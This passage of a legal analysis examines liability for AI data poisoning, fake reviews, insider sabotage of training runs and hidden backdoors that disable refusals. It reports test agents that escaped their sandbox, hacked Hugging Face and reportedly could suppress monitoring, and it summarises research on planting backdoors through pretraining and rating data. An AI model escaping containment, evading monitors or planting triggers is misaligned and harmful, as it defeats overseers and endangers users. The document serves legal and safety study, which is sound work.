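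Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned businesses from creating, buying or selling fake consumer reviews and testimonials, including those that AI writes for customers who don't exist. A business that knew or should have known it was breaking the rule faces a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, as set in 2025. If a company put the same fake testimonial on 40 websites and each posting counted as a separate violation, the maximum would exceed $2.1 million. Courts can impose far less, but a tenth of that maximum would still be about 30 times what Baifu paid.

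The rule would cover the user review among the Apollo-9 articles, but not necessarily the eight expert reviews, because it deals mainly with consumers and celebrities. It would also cover the two rankings if the seller published them on a site that it controlled and presented as independent. For the rest, the Commission could use its general power over deceptive practices. It would have to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, but not that anyone had believed it. 陈 and 朱 interpret Chinese law as setting a similar test. A first violation of the general ban on deceptive practices usually leads to an order to stop, without a civil penalty.

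Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, a U.S. federal statute that covers false statements in commercial advertising or promotion. A fake independent review can count as advertising or promotion. In *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), a supplement company alleged that the publisher of a supposedly neutral guide had taken hidden payments from a rival in return for a top ranking. The Ninth Circuit held that the guide could be commercial speech and sent the case back to the trial court.

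A competitor must also show that the false claim harmed its sales or reputation, or is likely to. If a chatbot stopped recommending a real wristband maker's product on the day the Apollo-9 appeared, the maker would still have to connect that change to lost customers. The claimant in Wuxi had an easier task because a search engine sends the customer to a page with the rival's link. Consumers can't sue under the Lanham Act, though state consumer-protection laws often give them a claim.

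### Wire fraud needs a scheme to get money or property

Wire fraud is the most serious American charge a dishonest marketer is likely to face, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors must prove that the marketer intended to defraud people and schemed to obtain money or property through a false statement that mattered. Someone who invents reviews of the Apollo-9, waits for chatbots to repeat them and takes $80 from each buyer has done both. The buyer doesn't need to have seen the reviews, because the seller used the chatbot to pass on the lie.

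A seller who delivers a real wristband may still be guilty of fraud if the seller lied about its ability to measure blood sugar. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor won painting work by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Supreme Court upheld the fraud conviction even though the government got the paint job it had paid for. A lie that induces someone to hand over money can be fraud even if the defendant didn't mean to leave the victim poorer overall.

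Protesters are much harder to charge. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), New Jersey officials had closed lanes leading to a bridge to punish a local mayor, under the pretence of a traffic study. The scheme cost public money, including overtime for toll collectors. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions because the officials had not set out to obtain property, and the wages were only a by-product. The cost of repairing a poisoned model is similar. Poison Fountain's organisers may want the developer to pay it, but they aren't trying to get the money themselves.

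Two prosecutions test how far wire fraud law extends when an automated system makes the payment. Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, used AI to produce hundreds of thousands of songs and had bots play them on streaming services. He calculated in 2017 that 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, for a daily total of 661,440 plays worth about $3,300 at half a cent each. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, and in March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit about $8 million.

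Because of Smith's plea, no appeals court has tested the theory in his case, but the theory was strong. The services paid for plays by human listeners and banned artificial ones. Smith had registered accounts under false names, spread the plays over many songs to avoid notice, and denied cheating when companies questioned him.

In 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded on Mango Markets, an automated cryptocurrency platform, and drove up the price of a token to which his positions were tied. He was then able to withdraw about $110 million from the platform against his paper gains. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but the trial judge overturned all three convictions in May 2025. The judge acquitted him of wire fraud because prosecutors hadn't proved a false statement. The platform had no rule against what Eisenberg did, and the price its software relied on was the real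 market price at the time. Prosecutors appealed, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

A marketer who invents a product gets little help from Eisenberg's defence, because the claim of "quantum entanglement sensing" is false. The defence would be more tempting if an AI agent bought the wristband for its user and no human read the page, because the seller could say it had deceived only a machine. But the user would still have paid for a wristband that doesn't exist, and the seller would have published the false description to get that money. I expect a court would treat the agent as buying on the user's behalf.

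## Sabotage by insiders, human and AI

An employee with access to the training system can change the data or the training software directly, without having to get past a filter, while a marketer who publishes a false page has to hope that a chatbot will find it and repeat it. Employees are also the easiest poisoners to prosecute, because permission to use an employer's computers doesn't include permission to damage the data or software on them. There is much less law on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, although some are now used inside the companies that build them.

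### The intern who stopped a colleague's training runs

In November 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, told its staff it had dismissed an intern for attacking a research team's training runs in June and July. It said he had been unhappy with how the team shared its resources and had written and altered code to interfere with the runs. According to ifeng, ByteDance sued him in Beijing's Haidian district court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in tort damages, 20,000 yuan in costs and a public apology.

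The intern, Tian Keyu, said on a podcast in October 2026 that another intern had been shutting down colleagues' programs to take over their processors, and that the team's leaders did nothing about it. He said he had GPT write a program to stop or freeze that intern's runs, and used it about five times over roughly ten days. DoNews quotes him denying that this was poisoning.

Five former colleagues give a very different account in a long signed statement published within 13 hours of the podcast. According to Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), they allege that the sabotage lasted almost five months. They say Tian altered the source code of PyTorch, the team's training software, and added noise to a language model on a shared server. One of the team's image generators was trained on text features from this model, so the noise would have corrupted its training data. Most of the other alleged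 tampering made runs crash or stall, so the alleged sabotage targeted the training process as well as the data.

The colleagues also dispute Tian's motive. Huxiu reported that the first project affected used fewer than 100 processors when nobody was monopolizing them, and that a stalled run wastes processors without freeing them for anyone else. These are one side's allegations, and Tian had not publicly answered the technical details by mid-October.

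The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which cites a ruling seen by Bloomberg. The 500,000 yuan is a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had claimed. The company had called rumours of more than $10 million in losses badly exaggerated. Tian says he accepts the award, but ByteDance has appealed, and the appeal court had not ruled by October, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). By then, Tian's new AI company had raised nearly $30 million.

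DoNews describes the case as a breach of contract but not a crime, though a civil court would not normally decide whether the conduct was criminal. After the Xi'an officials blocked an air-quality sensor, Chinese judges convicted them of damaging a computer system. A program written to freeze someone's training run seems to fit that offence at least as well, though prosecutors would also have to prove serious consequences.

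### Davis Lu's kill switch

Davis Lu, a software developer at the American power-equipment maker Eaton, lost some of his responsibilities and system access in a 2018 reorganisation. By August 2019 he had planted code that crashed the company's servers by starting new processes and never ending them. He also wrote a program called IsDLEnabledinAD, which checked whether his account was still enabled in Active Directory, the company's list of users. When Eaton disabled his account that September, the program locked out thousands of colleagues around the world.

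In March 2025 a jury in Ohio convicted Lu of intentionally damaging protected computers, an offence under the US hacking statute. Prosecutors put Eaton's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars, far above the statute's $5,000 threshold for a longer sentence. In August the judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release.

Prosecutors could charge an employee who corrupts a dataset with the same offence, although Lu did not poison any training data. They would look for the same sort of evidence as in his case. Lu had searched the internet for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly. He had also named one of his programs Hakai, a Japanese word for destruction, and put his initials in the name of another.

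### Permission to use a system and permission to damage it

An insider's natural defence is that the employer gave them the login. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, addressed this defence in *United States v. Thomas* (2017). Michael Thomas managed the computer systems at ClickMotive, a Texas software company, and was upset that it had fired a colleague. Over a weekend he deleted more than 600 files, disabled the backups and diverted executives' email, then resigned. Repairs cost the company more than $130,000.

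Thomas argued that deleting files and managing backups was part of his job, so he couldn't have caused damage "without authorization". The court upheld his conviction. ClickMotive had let him delete files to maintain its system, but it had never agreed to this damage, and he could hardly have thought it had. *Van Buren* doesn't help a defendant like Thomas, because the damage offence doesn't depend on whether his access was authorized.

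California reaches a similar result under its computer-crime statute, Penal Code section 502, which exempts acts within the scope of a person's employment, meaning acts reasonably necessary to the work. The exemption did not protect Terry Childs, a network engineer whose job was to run San Francisco's network and who refused for 12 days to give the city the passwords to it. A state appeals court upheld his conviction in 2013.

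Prosecuting an insider avoids several problems that prosecuting an artist would raise. The insider indisputably sends a command to the developer's computer, whereas a crawler fetches the artist's work. If the insider changes existing labels from "unsafe" to "safe", that damages the integrity of the dataset itself, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any model got worse. An insider who only adds false examples could still dispute the damage, as an artist could. The developer's logs may also identify the account that made each change.

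The difficult cases involve people whose job is to change data. Suppose an engineer who filters training data deletes 40,000 good examples and says they looked like spam. Bad judgement isn't a crime, so a prosecutor would need evidence that the engineer knew the examples were good or tried to hide the deletion. According to ifeng, Tian's former colleagues allege that he hid his changes with scripts that restored the original modification times of files he had altered, so that the faults would look random.

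When the podcast's host asked Tian whether the other intern's shutdowns resembled his own, Tian said the other intern's were more above board because that intern had administrator rights, according to ifeng. A lawyer for ByteDance could cite this to argue that Tian knew he had no permission to stop the runs.

### The employer's civil claims

An employer can sue an insider for breach of contract more easily than it can sue an outsider, because it wrote the contract and related policies. It still has to prove its loss, and employees rarely have enough money to pay for a large training run.

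Employees also owe a duty of loyalty, even if their contract has no term on sabotage. In New York, a court can make an employee give up the pay earned while disloyal, even if the employer lost nothing. An engineer on $25,000 a month who sabotaged training for five months could forfeit $125,000. The Haidian court's order about Tian's wages had a similar effect. Independent contractors usually owe a narrower duty, so a company would rely mainly on its contracts with them.

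Confidentiality duties matter only if the employee also reveals information, which an engineer who just changes labels does not do. But an engineer who tells an activist group which websites the developer trusts most, so that the group can plant false pages there, has probably broken a confidentiality clause and may have disclosed a trade secret. The developer could then sue over the disclosure even if the planted pages were never used to train a model.

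### Can a frightened employee claim whistleblower protection?

Suppose a researcher is convinced that her employer's next model could kill many people, so she spoils its training data. When her managers find out, she admits it and says she was acting as a whistleblower. That claim would almost certainly fail, because whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger, and she tried to remove it herself.

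California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects staff at the largest developers who are responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over them about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The state's general whistleblower law also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. The researcher could therefore report the model and, if training it would break the law, refuse to work on it, but neither right covers secretly altering the data.

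The English case *Bolton School v Evans* (2006) is close to her situation. A teacher believed that his school's new computer system was insecure, broke into it to prove the point, and then told the school. The school gave him a warning. He argued that the break-in was part of his disclosure, but the Court of Appeal held that the school had disciplined him for hacking, not for speaking up. The researcher's position is weaker than his because she created a fault instead of trying to expose one.

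If the researcher reported the model and also poisoned it, her report would remain protected, but her employer could still dismiss her for the poisoning. Once a California employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Logs of the altered files would probably meet that standard. In a criminal trial, she also couldn't easily argue that she had to break the law to prevent a greater harm, because the prosecutor would point out that she could have called the attorney general instead.

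### What a poisoned training run costs

Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days on 1,000 processors that cost $2.50 an hour each, or $60,000 a day in total. On day 10 an employee reverses the labels on part of the training data. The developer notices only after the run has finished that the model performs badly.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | 6 engineers × 200 hours × $100 | $120,000 |
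| Restoring the dataset | 300 hours × $100 | $30,000 |
| Retraining from the copy saved on day 10 | 20 days × $60,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Total | | $1,350,000 |

All three items have a good chance of counting as loss under the hacking statute. The developer couldn't claim another $600,000 for repeating the whole run unless it had reason to distrust the saved copy. It also couldn't claim both the 20 wasted days and the 20 repeated ones, since it would have paid for one of those periods anyway.

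The employee might argue that the repair cost the developer little extra, because it already owned the processors and paid its engineers salaries. In *United States v. Middleton* (2000), the Ninth Circuit let a jury count the hours that salaried staff had spent repairing an internet provider's systems, even though the company would have paid them regardless. The same reasoning could apply to processors, at least if the developer had other work for them. Revenue lost to a delayed launch is harder to include, because customers had never used the model, so the sabotage interrupted no service.

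The cost of the search depends on how well the saboteur hides the fault. Tian's former colleagues say that staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause of the failures. If the six engineers needed 17 weeks instead of five, the first item would rise from $120,000 to $408,000. The $5,000 threshold is easy to meet, since this developer spends that much on its processors every two hours.

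### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

When the saboteur is an AI agent, only the people and companies that built or deployed it can be prosecuted or sued. Two lawsuits against OpenAI are testing when those companies are liable for what an agent did.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the first lawsuit's account. OpenAI had left out the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking. The agents' only outside connection was supposed to be an internal copy of a software tool, but they used a flaw in that tool to reach the internet. In July they attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They used leaked credentials, then uploaded a malicious dataset that caused the platform's servers to reveal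 confidential information. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, looking for data that would raise their test scores.

The agents used the malicious dataset to break in and did not intend anyone to train on it, so the incident was not data poisoning.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. It alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 in three ways: knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, taking or using data, and introducing a "computer contaminant". Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue under section 502 itself, and Hugging Face has not done so. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant base a claim on a business's violation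 of another law.

That route requires LASST to show that it lost money or property. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the breach. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' group that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Such time counts only if it wasn't spent preparing the lawsuit. LASST is seeking an injunction but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

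### "The AI did it" as a defence

LASST also relies on California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026. Under this law, a company sued over harm allegedly caused by AI it developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore can't avoid liability simply by saying that its agents decided on their own to attack Hugging Face.

The section removes only one defence. A claimant must still prove every part of the claim, and a company may still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI could point out that its agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. LASST would answer that its own lost hours are the harm.

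Section 502's requirement that someone acted knowingly is a bigger problem for LASST. LASST alleges that the agents knew what they were doing, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A court may be reluctant to treat an agent's written reasoning as the company's knowledge, and section 1714.46 doesn't require it to. Wilful blindness is a more promising argument because it concerns what people at OpenAI suspected and chose not to check. LASST says OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on July 5 and restarted the tests two days later.

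California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the second suit on November 16, under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. A public official doesn't have to show a personal loss, so Bonta avoids LASST's first difficulty. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It adds that OpenAI learned of the breach only from Hugging Face. This helps show poor monitoring, but it would make it harder to prove that OpenAI knowingly broke in.

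Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation, according to *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (EconoTimes, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The penalty would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 violations, or $1.75 million for the July attack alone if it counted each of the 700 agents involved. For a company of OpenAI's size, the injunction and the claim to its profits matter far more than these penalties.

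### Would these laws cover poisoned data?

Both lawsuits concern intrusion into other people's computers. No court is known to have applied section 502 or section 1714.46 to poisoned training data. The two laws would fit some kinds of poisoning much better than others.

Section 502 defines a computer contaminant as a set of computer instructions designed to modify, damage, destroy, record or transmit information without its owner's permission. The standard examples are viruses and worms. Lu's kill switch would probably qualify, and so would a script that altered a colleague's training software. A reversed label or a cloaked picture would not, because neither contains instructions for a computer. Poison Fountain's buggy code does consist of instructions, but it is meant for training models, not for running on a computer. A developer would therefore have to argue that instructions can count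 as a contaminant even if nobody executes them.

Another part of section 502 looks more useful to a developer. It covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system and, without permission, adds, alters or deletes data. Because it includes adding data, it applies to people who only add false data, where EU and German law leave a gap. But the person must have accessed the system, so the offence fits an insider or an intruder and doesn't easily apply to an artist whose picture a crawler collected.

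Suppose a company asks its agent to improve a model's test score, and the agent breaks into a public hosting site and corrupts a dataset that competitors use. A competitor downloads the dataset and wastes $300,000 training on it. The company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. But the competitor might have no claim under section 502, because the agent never touched the competitor's computers and the altered file belonged to whoever published it. The publisher would have a better claim but may have lost only the few hours it took to restore the file. The competitor could allege that the company was negligent, but courts are usually reluctant to compensate purely financial losses.

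An agent could also damage the data of the company it works for. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint mentions agents inside OpenAI that could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If such an agent altered training data, the developer would be both the victim and the party responsible for the agent, so it would have nobody else to sue. A developer that had rented the agent from another company could sue the supplier, and section 1714.46 would stop the supplier from blaming the agent's autonomy. The supplier would probably rely instead on the liability cap in its contract.

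## Hidden backdoors that weaken a model's safety training

An employee who relabels dangerous answers as safe makes a model less careful with every user, and the developer's tests will probably reveal the change. A backdoor is harder to find because the model refuses harmful requests as usual until someone uses the trigger. An outsider may also be able to plant a backdoor, since developers can get refusal examples from public datasets and ratings from outside contractors.

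There is no known case of anyone planting a backdoor that weakens safety training in a commercial chatbot. But researchers have planted them in their own models many times, and their results would help a court assess the damage and the risk.

### The 250-document experiment

The best-known experiment, which apparently encouraged Poison Fountain's organisers, mostly tested backdoors unrelated to safety training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. One hundred didn't work, but 250 planted a backdoor in models of every size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

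In this experiment, the percentage of training data that was poisoned hardly mattered. The same 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier researchers had assumed that a poisoner must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

The trigger made the models write gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this effect because they could measure it during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from web text. They couldn't test at that stage whether a trigger switches refusals off, because the models hadn't yet been taught to refuse. Anthropic, which took part in the study, described the behaviour as "low-stakes". A user who gets gibberish knows at once that something is wrong, and the gibberish doesn't help anyone do harm,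 whereas a user who gets past a failed safeguard receives a fluent answer to a request the model should have refused. Poison planted in pretraining can cause that failure only if it survives the later training that teaches the model to refuse, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would.

The researchers did run a separate experiment on refusals. They further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor worked, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But they put the poisoned examples into the safety training itself and did no more safety training afterward.

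### Poisoned human ratings

Developers also teach refusals through human ratings. A reward model learns to predict which answers the raters prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that a poisoner could plant a backdoor by rating the harmful answer higher whenever a request contained the trigger. They estimated that the poisoner would need to corrupt about 5% of the ratings.

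That is a lot for one annotator. If 300 people supplied equal shares of the ratings, 15 would have to reverse all their choices on the same trigger. The contractor who admitted to choosing the worst answers worked alone and had no trigger, so they could at most have made the model slightly worse in general.

Some developers now skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the ratings, which makes poisoning easier. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that reversing 2% of the ratings made a small model answer every harmful test request containing the trigger. Six of the 300 annotators could reverse that many. With a reward model, reversing 5% of the ratings did almost nothing by itself.

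### Can safety training remove a backdoor?

Sanderson and colleagues also hid a backdoor in the examples that first teach a model to refuse. Poisoning 2% of those examples made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. The researchers then trained the models on clean ratings, and compliance fell almost to zero. But when they poisoned some of the ratings as well, the backdoor came back, sometimes with too little poison in either set to have worked alone. They concluded that the clean ratings had only "deactivated" the backdoor.

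A poisoner who reaches only one dataset may fail if the developer's later training is clean. But the developer can't be sure the attack failed, because a test after the clean training wouldn't detect the remaining traces of the backdoor.

Other experiments give less reason for confidence. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to misbehave when they saw a trigger. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training, including training on examples designed to provoke it. But the researchers controlled the whole process, while an outside poisoner controls only some of the data.

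*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) reports the year's strongest result. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models further on clean data, including safety examples, to operate a computer as agents. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command that would give an attacker control of the machine. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, 92.7% of test requests containing an ordinary-looking trigger produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 51.9% in a model less than half that size and 13.1% in the smallest. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

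Thirty-two attempts is a generous allowance, and a rare, artificial trigger succeeded on only 10.5% of requests in the largest model. The researchers also poisoned one thousandth of their training text, or about 100 million tokens (pieces of words), compared with about 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. The attack still had some effect at about 500,000 tokens. But the experiment concerned harmful commands, and the clean training did not target the particular command the poison had taught. A backdoor that switches off refusals would have to survive training that teaches the model to refuse, so it may be more fragile.

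*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the second model answered in German 72% of the time if the request mentioned Michael, and never if it mentioned another name.

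Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provided a contrast. If every example mentions Michael, nothing in the data links the hidden trait to that name in particular. They found a weaker effect with harmful behaviour, where clean examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.7% to 15.7% for prompts containing the trigger but did not raise it for normal prompts. A developer who checks a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

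All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They show that a stranger could plausibly plant a backdoor, but not how often one would survive a large developer's full training process.

### A refusal dataset with a hidden trigger

Suppose someone posts 10,000 examples meant to teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests on a public hub where developers share datasets, and describes them as clean and checked by hand. In a few hundred of them, the request contains a trigger and the answer helps instead of refusing. A small company trains its chatbot on the dataset. Months later, a user asks the chatbot how to make a firework at home. His message happens to contain the trigger, so the chatbot gives him instructions it would normally withhold, and the firework blows off two of his fingers.

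The main US charge would be the damage offence in the federal hacking statute, which requires a transmission. Uploading a file to the hub is certainly a transmission. The hub's computer suffers no harm, but the U.S. Code requires only that the damage come "as a result of such conduct" and does not require that it occur on the first computer to receive the file.

The uploader could argue that the company chose to download the file, just as an artist could argue that a crawler fetched the picture. The uploader's argument is weaker because the hub exists to distribute datasets to developers, so someone who posts refusal examples there can hardly claim they didn't expect anyone to train on them.

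In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues considered a similar attacker, who inserts malicious code into a public collection of AI models. They listed the damage offence as only "possible", partly based on whether the attacker had got past a technical barrier. The uploader in this example used an ordinary account and bypassed no barrier, but that shouldn't decide the case, because the damage offence doesn't require a break-in.

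Whether the chatbot counts as damaged depends partly on its condition before the company used the dataset. If it already refused dangerous requests, the poison made a working safeguard worse. If it had never refused anything, the uploader could say that the dataset improved it, because it now refuses most dangerous requests. A prosecutor would reply that a safeguard isn't sound if a stranger can bypass it, even if the chatbot had no safeguard before. That argument fits the Sixth Circuit's reading of "integrity" as soundness, but fits less easily with its reading of "impairment" as deterioration.

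The uploader would also have a poor defence in pointing out that the chatbot passes all its ordinary tests, since a backdoor is useful to an attacker precisely because those tests miss it.

### The false description

An artist's best defence may be that the developer took the picture without asking and accepted it as it was. The uploader can't use this defence, because the company relied on a lie about the dataset's contents when it took the dataset. Courts generally don't treat consent as valid when someone obtained it by lying about the nature of what they offered. The test in *Lennon* leads to the same result, since the company would obviously have refused if the uploader had asked permission to add a hidden trigger.

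The description also gives the company a claim for fraud, even without a contract. The company would have to show that the uploader knowingly made a false statement, intending developers to rely on it, and that the company reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. A licence that offers the data "as is" wouldn't normally protect the uploader from liability for a deliberate lie. It would be harder to show that trusting an anonymous stranger was reasonable. A court might expect the company to have looked at the data, but not necessarily to have found a carefully hidden trigger.

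A wire fraud charge would probably fail because the uploader wasn't trying to get money or property. It would be plausible if the uploader had sold the dataset or planned to use the trigger to extract a customer's valuable secrets.

The experiments by Clarke and colleagues make the word "clean" harder to interpret. The uploader might train a model on the dataset alone, find nothing wrong, and truthfully publish that result. If the uploader knew that the backdoor would appear once a developer added ordinary data, the statement would still be misleading, and fraud law can treat such a half-truth as a lie.

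Someone could also publish a dataset with a similar effect by accident. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that learn such hidden behaviour from data in which nobody planted a trigger. An expert's finding that a dataset created a backdoor would therefore not prove that the person who posted it had lied or meant harm.

### Who can sue the uploader?

The company has the strongest claim. If it spends $60,000 finding the trigger, removing the examples and retraining the chatbot, it can sue for that money under the hacking statute or for fraud. The statute probably wouldn't cover revenue lost when customers left after the accident, but a fraud claim might. The company would first have to identify the uploader, perhaps by suing an unnamed defendant and asking the court to order the hub to hand over its account records.

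The hub is in a weaker position because its servers stored and delivered the file as they were supposed to, so nothing on them was impaired. If its terms ban malicious uploads, it could sue for breach of contract, but closing the account would be quicker and cheaper. A suit could recover the cost of removing the dataset and warning people who had downloaded it, which might be 20 hours of staff time, or $2,000 at $100 an hour.

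The injured user probably has no claim under the hacking statute. Physical injury is one of the harms that can support a civil claim, but the claimant must also have suffered "damage" or "loss", which the statute defines mainly in terms of computers and the cost of responding to an offence. The user lost two fingers, but his computer was not harmed. The company, however, could rely on his injury to bring its own claim even if it had spent less than $5,000.

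The user would do better to sue for negligence or reckless misconduct, since his loss isn't purely financial. The uploader would blame the company for not finding the trigger, and the user for trying to make a firework. In most American states, a jury can reduce the award for the claimant's own carelessness. If the user lost $400,000 and the jury put 40% of the blame on him, he would be entitled to $240,000 in those states and nothing in a few others. If the firework had injured a neighbour instead, the neighbour's award would not be reduced for the user's carelessness. Either of them might also sue the company, which is easier to find than the uploader and probably has more money.

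### Longer sentences when people could be hurt

A loss of $5,000 is one of six harms that raise the maximum sentence for a first damage offence to ten years. Here a prosecutor could also rely on physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, or damage to ten or more computers within a year. A popular poisoned dataset could easily affect ten computers, as could a poisoned chatbot that a single company runs on ten servers.

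The maximum sentence is 20 years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury, or attempts to cause it, and life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes death, or attempts to. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the uploader intended to damage the model, but recklessness about the injury would be enough. An uploader who switches off refusals about explosives knows why the refusals are there. They might claim that nobody would use such a strange trigger by accident, but that would be hard to believe if the trigger was an ordinary phrase, like those that worked best for Hu and colleagues.

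Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer sentences when a hacking offence substantially disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, although the statute has no separate offence of damaging such infrastructure. The ten-year maximum also applies if the offence damages a computer used by or for the federal government in the administration of justice, national defence or national security. The prosecutor would not have to show that the uploader was aiming at the government, so this could apply even if the uploader had no idea that a defence contractor had downloaded the dataset.

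Britain has a more serious offence in section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act, *Unauthorised acts causing, or creating risk of, serious damage* (2015). A person commits it by knowingly doing an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, if the act causes serious damage or a significant risk of it and the person intends such damage or is reckless about it. The damage can be to human welfare or the environment anywhere, or to the economy or national security of any country. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act causes or risks serious damage to national security or serious harm through death, illness or injury.

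Section 3ZA would make it harder for the uploader to blame other people. Causing someone else to do an act counts as doing it, so the company's decision to download the file doesn't fully excuse the uploader. The act also doesn't have to be the direct or main cause of the damage, so the company's poor testing and the user's interest in fireworks would matter less than in a negligence case.

The prosecution would still have to prove a significant risk of serious damage, and the experiments would be important evidence. The defence could cite Sanderson and colleagues to argue that ordinary safety training would probably have suppressed the backdoor. The prosecution could answer with the results of Hu and colleagues, or show that the company's chatbot still responded to the trigger. A court might also doubt that one user's lost fingers amount to serious damage to human welfare. It would have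 far less doubt about a trigger that unlocked instructions for a biological weapon, even if nobody had used it. A trigger that produced only gibberish in an ordinary chatbot would fall well short of a significant risk of serious damage.

### The dataset and the cloaked picture compared

| Element | Artist's cloaked picture | Poisoned refusal dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | The artist posts it on a website, and a crawler fetches it | The uploader posts it on a hub that supplies data to developers |
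| Damage | The model may draw the wrong things | The model drops a safeguard when it sees the trigger |
| Permission | The artist makes no promise about the picture and may post an honest warning | The uploader gives a false description |
| Intent | The artist may only want developers to stay away | The trigger has little use except to defeat the safeguard |
| Danger to others | Wasted time and bad pictures | Possible injury or death |

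The two cases differ on transmission mainly in the evidence. Both people send a file to a computer that suffers no harm, but it is easier to prove that the uploader expected developers to take the file. The legal test for damage is the same in both cases, even though losing a safeguard is worse than getting a cat instead of a dog. The greater danger affects the sentence and may allow a charge under section 3ZA, but it doesn't make the model more "impaired" under the basic American offence.

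The false description makes the clearest legal difference. If the artist put the cloaked pictures on the same hub and called them clean training images, the artist would lose the best argument about permission, even though the purpose was still to protect the pictures. If the uploader had instead written "contains a backdoor, for research only", a developer who trained on the dataset anyway would have little basis for complaint, although the file would be just as dangerous.

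The artist's grievance makes more of a moral difference than a legal one. Many people would sympathise with someone whose work a developer took without asking, but not with someone who sabotaged data they gave away. An uploader who believed that AI companies had robbed artists could still be guilty.

### Researchers who poison to test defences

Most of the researchers who ran these experiments took little legal risk, because they damaged only their own copies of models. Sanderson and colleagues kept theirs in isolated environments and didn't release them. Souly and colleagues also used OpenAI's public service to customise GPT-3.5-turbo with poisoned examples. This changed only their own version of the model, not the one other customers used, although a company's terms could forbid such a test.

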